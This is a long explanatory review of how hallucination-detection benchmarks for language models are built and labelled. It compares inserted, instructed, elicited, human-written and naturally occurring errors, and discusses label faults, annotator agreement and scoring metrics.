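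People made 71,226 judgments on 12,719 items, an average of 5.6 per item, so labelling took a lot of human work even though making the errors did not. The researchers kept the 10,954 items on which the judges reached a consensus and dropped the other 14%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, which is high for judgments about meaning. Dropping disputed items makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes borderline cases that a detector would encounter in use.

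In a pilot study, Liu, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to find hallucinations in text written by GPT-3, but the annotators could not agree without an original text for comparison. The researchers therefore chose to edit Wikipedia text instead. An annotator who has the original passage only has to decide whether one changed word alters the meaning, rather than work out which statements need checking and find evidence about each. Manakul and colleagues later labelled GPT-3's writing successfully, but they had it write about subjects with Wikipedia articles, which gave their annotators something to compare it with.

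### Which replacements became hallucinations

Most replacement verbs still agreed with the original text, while nearly all replacement names were hallucinations. Many verbs have near-synonyms, so "made" can become "created" without changing the facts, but a book's author or a person's birthplace rarely has another correct name.

In HaDes, the kind of word marked partly predicts the label, so a detector can do better than chance without checking whether the text is true. For example, a program would do so if it flagged every marked name and passed every marked verb.

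Among the replacement words in HaDes, hallucinated ones had a higher average probability than ones consistent with the original text. This is surprising because many detectors treat a low-probability word as a sign that the model was unsure and may have hallucinated. A likely reason is that common words fit many sentences and so receive high probabilities, whether or not they preserve the facts of the passage. For example, "funeral" is easy to predict after "attended her", but a rarer word might be closer to the original meaning.

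The way the dataset was built probably affected the result too. The researchers took every replacement from BERT's ten most likely options, then used GPT-2 to select the most predictable version of the passage. These steps removed most of the improbable words that a probability-based detector could catch. The result therefore shows that fluent errors exist, but it is weak evidence about the probabilities of natural errors, which models make when generating their own text.

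Detectors trained on HaDes did only moderately well. Two simple classifiers that used statistics such as word probability and word frequency were 62% and 64% accurate. Detectors based on larger pretrained language models reached 72–73% when they could read the text on both sides of the marked word, and 70–72% when they could read only the text before it, as when a model is still writing. According to Luo and colleagues, a BERT-based detector improved quickly as it received more of the surrounding text, then levelled off at a window of about 80 words. Much of the useful evidence was therefore in the passage itself, as in the funeral example.

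*UHGEval* (2023) raises the same doubt about HaDes as Manakul and colleagues, because altered words are distributed differently from the errors a model makes when it generates text freely.

### The case for editing in 2026

By November 2026, benchmarks with hand-labelled natural errors were common, but some researchers still preferred to insert errors. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, introduce HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of true and altered texts in English and Chinese. They give four reasons for making their own errors:

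- natural hallucinations are relatively infrequent;
- they appear unpredictably;
- they vary from model to model;
- they are costly to label.

Inserting errors lets a benchmark's builder decide how many of each type to include. A builder who waits for natural errors may collect hundreds of wrong dates and very few wrong places, and the mix will change with the next model. *HAD* (2025), which trains detectors on synthetic errors, also argues for them on grounds of cost and control, but acknowledges that they cannot capture the full diversity of natural errors.

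Qiu and colleagues based their edits on mistakes that models make. They calculated how often different kinds of entity appeared in false statements, using model-written text whose individual facts had already been checked. Numbers and dates had especially high error rates. They used these results to derive three kinds of edit: giving one entity's attributes or actions to another, changing a number or date, and inventing a plausible detail.

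Three language models from different companies made the edits in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. Each edit has one of three difficulty levels. In an "obvious" example, an Israeli music duo based in Tel Aviv becomes a Norwegian duo based in Reykjavik. In a "moderate" example, an actress's season of the television show *Bigg Boss* changes from 16 to 13. In a "subtle" example, a song's 29 weeks in the charts become 28 and its record number changes by one digit.

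HaluCheck uses automatic checks for most of the labelling that people did in HaDes. Three language models score each altered text, which stays in the benchmark only if every score is high enough. People then inspected 100 items from each part of the benchmark. In the English texts, all the item labels and 98% of the edits were valid, but the inspectors were confirming known labels, which is easier than finding the errors independently. Editing also made the English texts slightly less predictable to a language model, raising perplexity from 11.05 to 12.14.

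Automatic checks do not remove every sign that an example was constructed. In *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of responses from models that use external tools, 99% of the examples in one error category initially ended with a phrase beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have identified the category from that phrase alone. The endings were rewritten, and the same patterns were added to correct responses.

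HaluCheck has two other parts. For one, models were instructed to write encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that do not exist. The other starts from records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with external tools. The builders alter one step and adjust the later steps to match. In one example, a database returns an author's ID as 5, and in the altered record the agent reports it as 8. These edits were harder to make well. In the inspected samples, 92% of the English agent edits were valid, but only 84% of the Chinese ones.

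Qiu and colleagues asked 14 language models to find the errors. A model could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. The table shows results for six of the models on English material. The accuracy in the third column, calculated from the published figures, counts only items where the model gave a definite answer.

| Model | Accuracy on edited text, half credit for "uncertain" (%) | Answered "uncertain" (%) | Accuracy when definite (%) | F1 for locating the errors (%) | Accuracy on agent records (%) |
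|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 16.6 | 92 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 0.9 | 82 | 60.1 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 8.5 | 74 | 47.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 75 | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3 | 55.6 | 84 | 42.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 1.6 | 55 | 23.7 | 52.8 |

A detector that answered "uncertain" every time would score 50%, and the smallest model scored only slightly higher. The scoring rule also affects the ranking. GPT-5 Mini scored below GPT-5.4 overall but was right more often when it gave a definite answer, perhaps because it answered "uncertain" on the harder items.

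The same rule explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of only 53% on the English descriptions of invented entities, although it never called one of them true. It answered "uncertain" on 93.2% of them, which earned half credit (46.6 points), and correctly flagged the other 6.8%, for a total of 53.4. A user might reasonably prefer this caution to a confident guess.

Finding an error's location was harder than noticing that a text contained one. Edited data is most useful for testing location, because the builders know where they made every change and can score answers without asking annotators to agree on boundaries. On average, the models recognized 88% of texts with obvious edits, 77% with moderate edits and 82% with subtle ones. Unexpectedly, subtle edits were easier to detect than moderate ones, possibly because the builders sometimes added an invented detail to a subtle example they had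 already altered, giving the models a second error to notice.

Qiu and colleagues also compared the 14 models' scores on the edited texts with their scores on 400 texts from benchmarks of natural errors. The correlation in accuracy was 0.95 for English and 0.87 for Chinese, so models that did well on the edits generally did well on natural errors too. For English agent records, they used a separate set of 693, and the correlation was only 0.17, which is not statistically significant. These figures are for language models prompted to act as detectors, so other kinds of detector, such as probes, might not rank the same way on edits and natural errors.

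After training on HaluCheck's edited examples, two small Qwen3 models got better at finding its errors but worse on English text and agent records from other benchmarks. Those English texts were false answers that a model had been told to write, so learning to find one kind of constructed error did not help the models find another.

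## Asking models or people to write errors

Editing a true text leaves most of it unchanged, which limits the kinds of errors it can produce. For more variety, a benchmark builder can ask a language model to write a false answer, give models questions they probably can't answer, or ask people to invent mistakes. These methods differ in whether a person or a model chooses the error and assigns the label. If one model does both and nobody checks the labels, some will probably be wrong.

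### False answers on instruction

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write 30,000 false texts. A third were answers to HotpotQA questions, a third were replies in conversations about stored facts, and a third were summaries of news articles. For each question, ChatGPT received the right answer and a passage of related knowledge. The instructions asked for a plausible but false answer and described four ways to produce one:

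- contradict the passage;
- misunderstand the question;
- answer too generally or too specifically;
- draw a conclusion that the passage does not support.

One example in the instructions is the question of which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. The instructions allowed ChatGPT to make each false answer about five words longer than the right one, so a detector might exploit the difference in length.

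ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each item, one from instructions given all at once and one from instructions given in stages, and then chose between them. Li and colleagues wanted the more plausible candidate because it would be harder to detect. However, their prompt asked for the "best and correct answer", and its examples paired a right answer with a wrong one. They expected that, given two wrong answers, ChatGPT would choose the one closer to the truth.

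ChatGPT therefore chose the errors, and an answer was labelled as hallucinated because ChatGPT had been told to include one. People labelled only a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests, such as one for the oldest photo of a cat. The researchers had ChatGPT respond three times to each of 52,000 requests and kept the 5,000 requests whose responses differed most. Three people labelled each response, with agreement of 0.81 (Fleiss's kappa), and the majority found hallucinations in 977 (19.5%). The rate across all 52,000 requests was probably lower, because the selection favoured requests that ChatGPT answered inconsistently.

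Li and colleagues then asked 11 models to identify the hallucinations. ChatGPT was 62.6% accurate on answers to questions and 58.5% on summaries, where guessing would give about 50%. It was 79.4% accurate on the general responses, but none of the 11 models beat the 80.5% that a program would have scored there by never reporting a hallucination.

### Two ways the labels can be wrong

ChatGPT may write a true answer when asked for a false one. One HaluEval question asks which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative", and ChatGPT's false answer is "Labour Party". If ChatGPT had written "the Tories", the answer would have been true but still labelled a hallucination.

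The choice between candidates could make this fault more common. If each of the two candidates independently has a 5% chance of being right by accident, picking one at random would mislabel 5% of the items. If ChatGPT always picks a right answer when there is one, as the prompt asks, the share rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Some of the instructions also allow true answers. "A US highway" is too general an answer to the Zilpo Road question, but it is true. One pattern for summaries adds true information that is not in the article. A detector that checks facts against the world would correctly accept that information but still be marked wrong.

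Text labelled correct can also contain errors. HaluEval takes its correct texts from existing datasets and treats them as true. If the original summary of an article contains an unsupported detail and a detector flags it, the flag counts as a false alarm.

Both faults lower the score a perfect detector can get. If a share *f* of the supposed errors are true and a share *g* of the supposedly correct texts are false, a perfect detector's measured accuracy on a balanced test is 1 − (*f* + *g*)/2. With *f* at 9.75% and *g* at 4%, it would score 93%.

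### Altering correct answers in HaluBench

A model can also alter a correct answer, as in HaluCheck. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Lynx* for part of HaluBench, a benchmark of about 15,000 answers to questions about supplied documents. They built HaluBench to test Lynx, a detector made by further training Llama 3 models.

| Source of questions | Items | Answers labelled correct | Answers labelled hallucinated |
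|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 1,000 each | Unaltered reference answers | Reference answers altered by GPT-4o |
| HaluEval questions | 10,000 | Reference answers from HotpotQA | ChatGPT's instructed errors |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Model responses that people passed | 160 model responses that people marked |

For the first four datasets, the researchers gave GPT-4o a question, its reference answer and the supporting text. They asked it how to change the answer subtly so that it would be wrong but still look valid. One item describes an American football game in which a Kansas City Chiefs player kicked a 42-yard field goal and a St. Louis Rams player kicked a 41-yard one. The question is which team made the longest kick, and the altered answer is "Rams".

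GPT-4o therefore produced the hallucinated half by altering correct answers. The other half consists of unaltered reference answers to different questions. Neither half contains answers that a model gave when simply asked the questions.

The introduction to *Lynx* describes the method as altering model responses, but the method section and the prompt both specify reference answers. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) describes Lynx's training data as annotated responses from various models. According to the method section of *Lynx*, that description could apply at most to the quarter of the training data that came from RAGTruth. The rest came from DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA, with half the answers altered.

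People checked 50 items from each of the four altered datasets and agreed with 90–96% of the labels, or about 187 of the 200. Either kind of label fault could explain the other 13 or so. There is also a doubtful case in a table of example hallucinations in *Lynx*. The question is what kind of test can diagnose COVID-19, and the answer is "rRT-PCR test". According to the passage beside it, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed an rRT-PCR test to diagnose COVID-19. The answer looks correct, so either the label is wrong or the researchers printed a correct item in the wrong table.

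Training mainly on altered answers helped Lynx find more of them. On DROP, accuracy rose from 69.4% for the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 86.4% for Lynx. On RAGTruth, the only part of HaluBench with natural errors, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.2%. When Ravi and colleagues added about 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, accuracy there reached 85.8%.

### Having people check every altered text

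In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write errors and had people check for cases where it had failed to do so. They took answers from TruthfulQA and summaries of conversations, and translated them from English into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. GPT-4o then inserted one error into each text. The researchers assigned the type of error at random, and GPT-4o chose the details.

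Suppose the original text is "Ada Lovelace wrote notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine". An entity error might replace Babbage with Michael Faraday. A relation error might replace "wrote notes on" with "built". A sentence-level error would add a new claim, such as that she taught at Cambridge.

Abdaljalil and colleagues define the edit in terms of the separate propositions that a text contains. If P(*y*\*) is the set of propositions in the original and P(*ỹ*) the set in the edited version, then

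P(*ỹ*) = (P(*y*\*) \ Δ⁻) ∪ Δ⁺, where |Δ⁺| = 1 and Δ⁺ ∩ P(*y*\*) = ∅.

Δ⁻ contains the propositions that the edit removes, and Δ⁺ contains the one it adds. In the relation error, Δ⁻ is the proposition that Lovelace wrote notes on the engine, and Δ⁺ is the proposition that she built it. Under this definition, the added proposition must be absent from the original but need not be false, so a true addition would also count as a hallucination.

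Two native speakers of each language compared every edited text with its original, without knowing which type of error GPT-4o had tried to insert. They labelled each text with the type of error they found, or with a 0 if it contained no error or was ungrammatical. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi, an average of 0.78. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion, and the researchers dropped the texts labelled 0. More texts failed in Turkish and Hindi, largely because changing a relation often produced bad grammar.

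This check addresses the first label fault but not the second, because the annotators compared each edit with its original without verifying that the original was true. The second fault matters less here because the researchers showed each model both the original and the edited text and asked which type of error the edit contained. Models never had to recognise a text as correct, so the test measures how well they classify known errors, not how well they detect them.

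GPT-4o did best, at 88.6% on English answers, followed by GPT-4.1 at 87.1%. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the errors.

### Withholding the evidence

Builders can also get errors without asking for them. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, made PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 answers in 14 languages, in four steps:

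1. **Write questions.** GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of varying difficulty, with answers.
2. **Collect answers.** Other models, 24 in all across the dataset, answer the questions without seeing the passage.
3. **Mark errors.** GPT-4o compares each model's answer with the passage and its own answer, and marks the words that disagree with them.
4. **Filter.** Automatic checks remove refusals, badly marked answers, and questions that are subjective or make no sense without the passage.

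For example, GPT-4o might be given the encyclopedia line about Ada Lovelace and write a question about when she was born. A small model that is not shown the line answers, "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1825." GPT-4o should then mark "1825" as the error.

The answering models make the errors without being asked to, and GPT-4o labels them. The labelling cost an estimated $535. To check the labels, three people marked errors in 100 English answers, and the researchers measured overlap using intersection over union, which is the number of characters that both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one marked. If one annotator marks "1825" and another marks "in 1825", the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57.

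The average overlap between two people was 0.77, and GPT-4o's overlap with everything any of the three people had marked was 0.71. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the people nearly as much as they agreed with each other, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. The check did not cover the other 13 languages.

Rykov and colleagues also trained small detectors on these labels. The best one reached an overlap of 0.71 on the English test answers, compared with 0.46 for methods based on the answering model's word probabilities. The trained detector had an advantage because it could read the passage and had learned from labels by GPT-4o, which also labelled the test.

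### Whether elicited errors are natural

The PsiloQA paper lists the dataset's answers as "natural" in a table, because nobody inserted the errors, but calls the dataset "synthetic" in a section heading. Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on PsiloQA, later used it as an example of their semi-natural category.

The errors are arguably natural because the answering models were meant to answer correctly and nobody changed their words. Withholding the passage also reproduces a common situation, in which people ask chatbots factual questions without supplying a document.

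Having a model answer without the source passage does not reproduce the conditions of a system that gives the model a document to work from. A model with a document can misread it or combine two of its facts wrongly, whereas a model without one can only misremember or guess. The resulting errors may be easier to find, because a detector that reads the passage has information the answering model lacked.

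The procedure also affects how often errors occur. About 80% of PsiloQA's answers contain at least one marked error, partly because the questions ask for specific facts and the filter removes refusals. The individual errors are still natural for questions asked without a document.

Another way to elicit errors is to choose hard prompts. In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) argued that many detection benchmarks relied on weak, older models whose extreme errors were easy to detect. They built their own collection, RealHall, from tasks that were hard for the models of the time and resembled practical uses. A model answered the questions and made its own mistakes. HaluBench shares two of RealHall's sources, DROP and COVID-QA, but its errors on them came from GPT-4o altering the reference answers. Friel and Sanyal worked for a company that sells hallucination detection, and their detector came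 first on RealHall with an AUROC of 0.78.

Some evidence suggests that training on elicited errors helps detectors find natural ones. Rykov and colleagues trained one detector on PsiloQA's English answers and another on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. On the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark of model outputs with human labels, the PsiloQA detector reached an overlap of 0.59 and the RAGTruth detector reached 0.40. On FavaBench, both reached about 0.14. The difference on Mu-SHROOM may have other causes, because the PsiloQA training set was several times larger and its answers came from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's.

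### Errors written by people

A benchmark made from one model's outputs may become outdated when a newer model replaces it, and a detector may learn patterns specific to that model instead of how to find errors. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether people could write the errors instead. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The questions are about images, but the dataset still allows an unusually direct comparison of human-written and model-written answers because the same group of annotators labelled both.

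Five models wrote 18,400 of the answers. The researchers chose half of these at random and used Gemma 3, one of the five models, to preselect the other half for a better balance of error types. They also wrote 400 answers themselves, then machine-translated each into the other three languages and corrected the translations, bringing this set to 1,600.

The writers had to imitate a model's style and include one type of mistake that a reader could spot from the image alone. They could invent or misdescribe something, misread visible text, or miscount. The writers chose the errors, but three annotators independently labelled each answer.

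Agreement on whether an answer contained an error, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.57 for human-written answers, 0.46 for preselected ones and 0.41 for random ones. For a yes-or-no label, the version of alpha used here equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of annotator pairs that agree, so pairs agreed on 78.5% of human-written answers and 70.5% of random ones. The writers had to make their mistakes discoverable, so they probably produced fewer borderline cases than a model would. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the human-written errors are more realistic.

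Mickus and colleagues also used Gemma 3 as a detector. It chose among five types of error and "no hallucination", and its choice counted as right if it matched that of at least one annotator. In a further test, they used ten models as detectors in each of the four languages, which gave 40 F1 scores for each source of answers. The last column of the table shows how closely the scores on each model's answers tracked those on human-written answers.

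| Who wrote the answers | Annotator agreement | Gemma 3's accuracy | Correlation with scores on human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 | 0.66 | – |
| Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Gemma 3 was more accurate on the human-written answers than on any model's answers, including its own. One possible reason is that Gemma 3 often flagged correct answers. These false alarms barely lower accuracy when nearly every answer contains an error, as the human-written ones do by design. The human-written set therefore gives a poor estimate of how often a detector would raise false alarms on whole answers.

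Detectors' scores on human-written answers correlated with their scores on the models' answers about as strongly as their scores on one model's answers correlated with those on another's. Human-written answers may therefore be good enough for ranking detectors, even though they overstate accuracy. However, the ten detectors came from only three model families and ranged from 2 to 38 billion parameters, and such large differences in size may have made the rankings easier to reproduce.

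Some detectors use a model's internal activations, which human-written answers don't come with, so Mickus and colleagues ran LLaVA-NeXT on each finished answer and recorded its activations. A detector based on these activations had an F1 of about 0.20 on both human-written and randomly chosen answers. But a model's activations may differ between processing someone else's mistake and generating its own.

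## Labelling by hand what models actually wrote

Other benchmarks give a model an ordinary task and have people look for mistakes in what it writes, rather than arranging for errors by editing texts, telling models to write falsehoods or withholding evidence. Nobody knows in advance whether there are mistakes or where they are, so the annotators have to check every statement. They also need rules for what counts as one statement and how wrong it has to be to be marked as an error.

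### The WikiBio GPT-3 dataset

Manakul and colleagues used this method to build the dataset they tested SelfCheckGPT on. They started from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and picked 238 people at random from the longest 20% of its articles, which kept out very obscure subjects. Without showing GPT-3 the articles, they prompted it with the words "This is a Wikipedia passage about" and each person's name. The resulting passages contained 1,908 sentences, about eight per person.

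Annotators labelled each sentence by following a flowchart with two questions:

1. **Is the sentence related to the subject?** If not, it is "major inaccurate" and scores 1.
2. **Is it factual, going by Wikipedia or a web search?** If not, it is "minor inaccurate" and scores 0.5. If so, it is "accurate" and scores 0.

They found 39.9% of the sentences to be major inaccurate, 33.1% minor inaccurate and 27.0% accurate.

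Suppose GPT-3 had written: "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician. She was born in London in 1825. She won an Olympic medal in rowing." The first sentence is related to Lovelace and true, so it scores 0. The second is related to her but gives the wrong year, so it scores 0.5. One annotator might call the third a major inaccuracy because it has nothing to do with the real Lovelace. Another might count it as related to her, since it is still a sentence about her, and call it minor. Manakul and colleagues describe a major inaccuracy both as a sentence that is entirely hallucinated and as one unrelated to the topic, and the rowing sentence fits the first description better than the second.

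Only 201 of the 1,908 sentences had two annotators, and the rest had one. When two annotators disagreed, the worse label was used, so the rowing sentence would score 1 and the whole biography would average 0.5. Merging the major and minor labels raised kappa from 0.595 to 0.748. It would also remove the disagreement about rowing, since both annotators thought the sentence was inaccurate. The worse-label rule makes the standard slightly uneven, because a sentence with two annotators had two chances of a bad label instead of one.

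With the two inaccurate labels merged, random guessing scores an AUPRC of 72.96, so the word-probability detector's 83.2 is only about 38% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. F1 is even less informative. On this dataset, a detector that caught 80% of inaccurate sentences and wrongly flagged 40% of accurate ones would get an F1 of 0.82, lower than the 0.84 it would get by flagging every sentence.

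Almost every passage here contains an error, so a yes-or-no label on whole passages would barely distinguish them. Manakul and colleagues instead averaged the sentence scores within each passage and tested whether detectors ranked the passages in the same order as those averages.

### Splitting sentences into claims

A sentence such as "She was born in London in 1825" can be right about the place and wrong about the year. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) collected biographies of 183 people from three systems. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. A benchmark builder can give mixed sentences their own label, as Manakul and colleagues did with "minor inaccurate", but Min and colleagues argue that partial support is subjective and may lower agreement between annotators. The other option is to fail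 any sentence that contains an error, but then a sentence with one wrong year gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

Min and colleagues labelled individual facts instead, so that annotators didn't have to decide how bad a half-true sentence was. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, split each biography into short statements, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then checked each statement against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

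The splitting step brings its own arbitrary choices. Take the original Lovelace biography, whose third sentence said that she wrote notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. One person might list six claims:

- she was English;
- she was a mathematician;
- she was born in London;
- she was born in 1825;
- she wrote notes on the Analytical Engine;
- the engine was Babbage's.

Five of the six claims are true, or 83%. Someone who splits neither "English mathematician" nor "notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine" gets four claims, of which 75% are true. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn that claim-level results aren't interchangeable when benchmarks split text by different rules.

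Checking claims one at a time can also miss an error in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) studies biographies that combine true facts about different people with the same name, so each claim passes even though the person described doesn't exist. For the paper, freelance fact-checkers labelled 300 paragraphs of about 21 claims each. Two annotators gave a claim the same label 74–85% of the time, depending on which model had written it.

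Wikipedia isn't a complete reference either. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 unsupported statements from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before answering. Three were labelling mistakes. In one, the system wrote that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*, which appears on Wikipedia's page on *Românul* but not on its page on Arbore. In another of the 30 cases, Wikipedia contradicted itself. Someone had to read a whole page to label seven more, often because the page lacked a fact it should have contained if true.

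### Where a span begins and ends

Marking the wrong words avoids splitting the text into claims, but annotators then have to agree on where each error starts and ends. If a birth year is wrong, one annotator might mark "1825", another "in 1825" and a third "born in London in 1825". The first two agree about what is wrong and differ only in how much they marked. The third may think that London is wrong too.

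Mu-SHROOM keeps each annotator's marks instead of merging them, so the size of this problem can be measured. Belikova and Rykov (October 2026) compared annotators two at a time on its English test set, which has 154 outputs and 1,665 sets of marks. In 6,280 pairs, both annotators had marked something but not exactly the same characters. In 1,403 of these pairs (22.3%), both had marked the same number of separate spans, and one annotator's marks were nested inside the other's, like "1825" inside "in 1825". The other pairs, more than three-quarters of the total, disagreed about something besides how tightly to draw the boundary, such as how many errors there were or which words were wrong.

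They then treated one annotator as a detector and scored that person's marks against two references made from the other annotators' marks. The narrow reference contains the characters that most of them marked, and the broad one contains every character that any of them marked.

| Metric | Narrow reference | Broad reference | Nested cases only | One character marked per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
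| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Exact span F1 gives credit only when the marked span has the same boundaries as the reference. An annotator scored only 0.288 against the majority of the others, so a detector with a similar score might be locating errors as well as a person does. Character F1 gives partial credit for overlap, so marking "1825" when the reference is "in 1825" scores 0.73.

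Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which accepts any prediction that lies wholly inside a reference span. A prediction of "1825" gets full credit if the reference is "in 1825", but a prediction of "in 1825" gets none if the reference is "1825". The table's last column shows that a detector that marks a single character inside each error scores a perfect 1.000, although on average it has marked only 3.1% of the characters. The measure would be easy to exploit if used alone, and Belikova and Rykov recommend it as a supplement to overlap scores.

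### RAGTruth

The largest hand-marked collection of spans, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and a model answers from them. It contains 17,790 responses from six models, each given the same 2,965 tasks. In response to ordinary requests, the models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarized news articles, and wrote overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp records and reviews.

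Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields, at $25 an hour. Each annotator saw the source material and all six responses on one page, highlighted every unsupported span and gave it one of four types. The types were evident conflict and subtle conflict, which contradict the source, and evident and subtle baseless information, which add to it. In one example, the source recommends a 3D ultrasound scan between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. A model's response gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures, and the annotator marked the phrase as an evident conflict. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably.

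If a model wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards and the record didn't mention cards, the statement might well be true, but Niu and colleagues counted it as a hallucination because the task was to write from the source. They tagged such spans "implicit_true" so that anyone testing for factuality could treat them differently. Some models also misread blank fields, for example writing that a restaurant had no outdoor seating when that field was empty. Niu and colleagues counted these spans as hallucinations too and gave them a separate tag.

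Annotators found hallucinations in 43.1% of responses overall, but in 68.6% of the business overviews and 28–31% of the answers and summaries. Rates differed even more between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of the responses but only 807 of the 7,664 that contained hallucinations. On the full collection, a program that flagged every response from the other four models and none from these two would have a recall of 89%, a precision of 58% and an F1 of 0.70 without reading the sources. Flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.60. A detector that recognizes a weaker model's style gets much of this advantage, so using natural errors doesn't protect a benchmark from shortcuts.

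According to *CORTEX* (2026), a June paper on a token-level detector, RAGTruth was still the only public RAG benchmark whose human-marked spans were fine enough to test detection token by token. Gaps in its labels therefore matter. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revised version with 3,540 additional spans. The revision differs from the original labels in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked nothing.

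Some of the new spans mark clear errors that the original labels missed. One source reported that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and a model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". But 56% of the new spans are generalizations that go beyond the source or inferences stated as fact, and annotators can reasonably disagree about how much inference a summary may contain. The revision probably both corrects mistakes and applies a stricter standard.

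### Conversations with real users

Researchers supplied the requests for WikiBio GPT-3 and RAGTruth. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, argue that such requests are simpler and more uniform than what people ask chatbots. They built AuthenHallu from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of a million conversations that users had with at least 25 models from April to August 2023. AuthenHallu takes both its questions and its answers from those conversations.

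The researchers kept English conversations with exactly two exchanges and removed those that were toxic, duplicate or incomplete, or had very short or very long questions. This left about 48,000. They grouped these by topic and dropped the groups about stories and computer code, where hallucinations are hard to judge. From the remaining 25,600 they took 400, choosing from each group in proportion to its size and picking the conversations closest to the group's centre. The sample therefore mostly leaves out unusual requests.

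Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.591. One of the three labelled the other 200 conversations alone. Of the 800 responses, 251 (31.4%) contained hallucinations. The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and also for questions about dates.

Those figures use a broad definition of hallucination. The annotators sorted hallucinations into 157 that conflict with facts, 85 that conflict with the user's request and 9 that are internally inconsistent. In one example of a conflict with the request, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what the drug is. The quoted description contains nothing false, and many people would call the response evasive, not hallucinated. Without the 85 conflicts with the user's request, the rate would be 20.8%.

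Scores are easier to interpret on AuthenHallu than on WikiBio GPT-3 because hallucinations are less common in it. The imaginary detector that catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 40% of correct items would have an F1 of 0.60 on AuthenHallu, where flagging everything scores 0.48. On WikiBio GPT-3, the same detector scored lower than flagging everything. Ren and colleagues tested six language models as detectors. The best, Qwen-3-32B, reached an F1 of 0.64, and the worst, Mistral-7B, reached 0.38 because it missed 72% of the hallucinations.

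### Whether a reference makes labels reliable

Annotators should agree more when they have a correct answer to compare with, and the highest reported agreement comes from such a case. For *Halluscoring 2026*, annotators checked 14,059 model answers to 827 Arabic questions against verified answers and supporting evidence, and kappa was 0.94–0.98. One question was what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered "1945". According to the verified answer, he graduated that year from the University of Damascus, so the annotators could see at once that the model had accepted a false premise.

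The table compares this with other datasets. Where researchers published only the percentage of matching labels, the kappa in brackets is a rough conversion. It assumes both annotators used each label as often as it appears in the dataset.

| Dataset | What annotators could check against | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScore answers | Verified answer and evidence | Whole answer | Cohen's kappa 0.94–0.98 |
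| HalluTruthQA | Verified answer | Whole answer | Cohen's kappa 0.92 |
| FActScore | English Wikipedia | One claim, three labels | 88–96% (kappa about 0.73–0.93) |
| RAGTruth | Supplied documents | Whole response | 91.8% (kappa about 0.83) |
| WikiBio GPT-3 | Wikipedia and the web | One sentence, two labels | Cohen's kappa 0.75 |
| AuthenHallu | No prepared reference | Whole response | Fleiss's kappa 0.59 |
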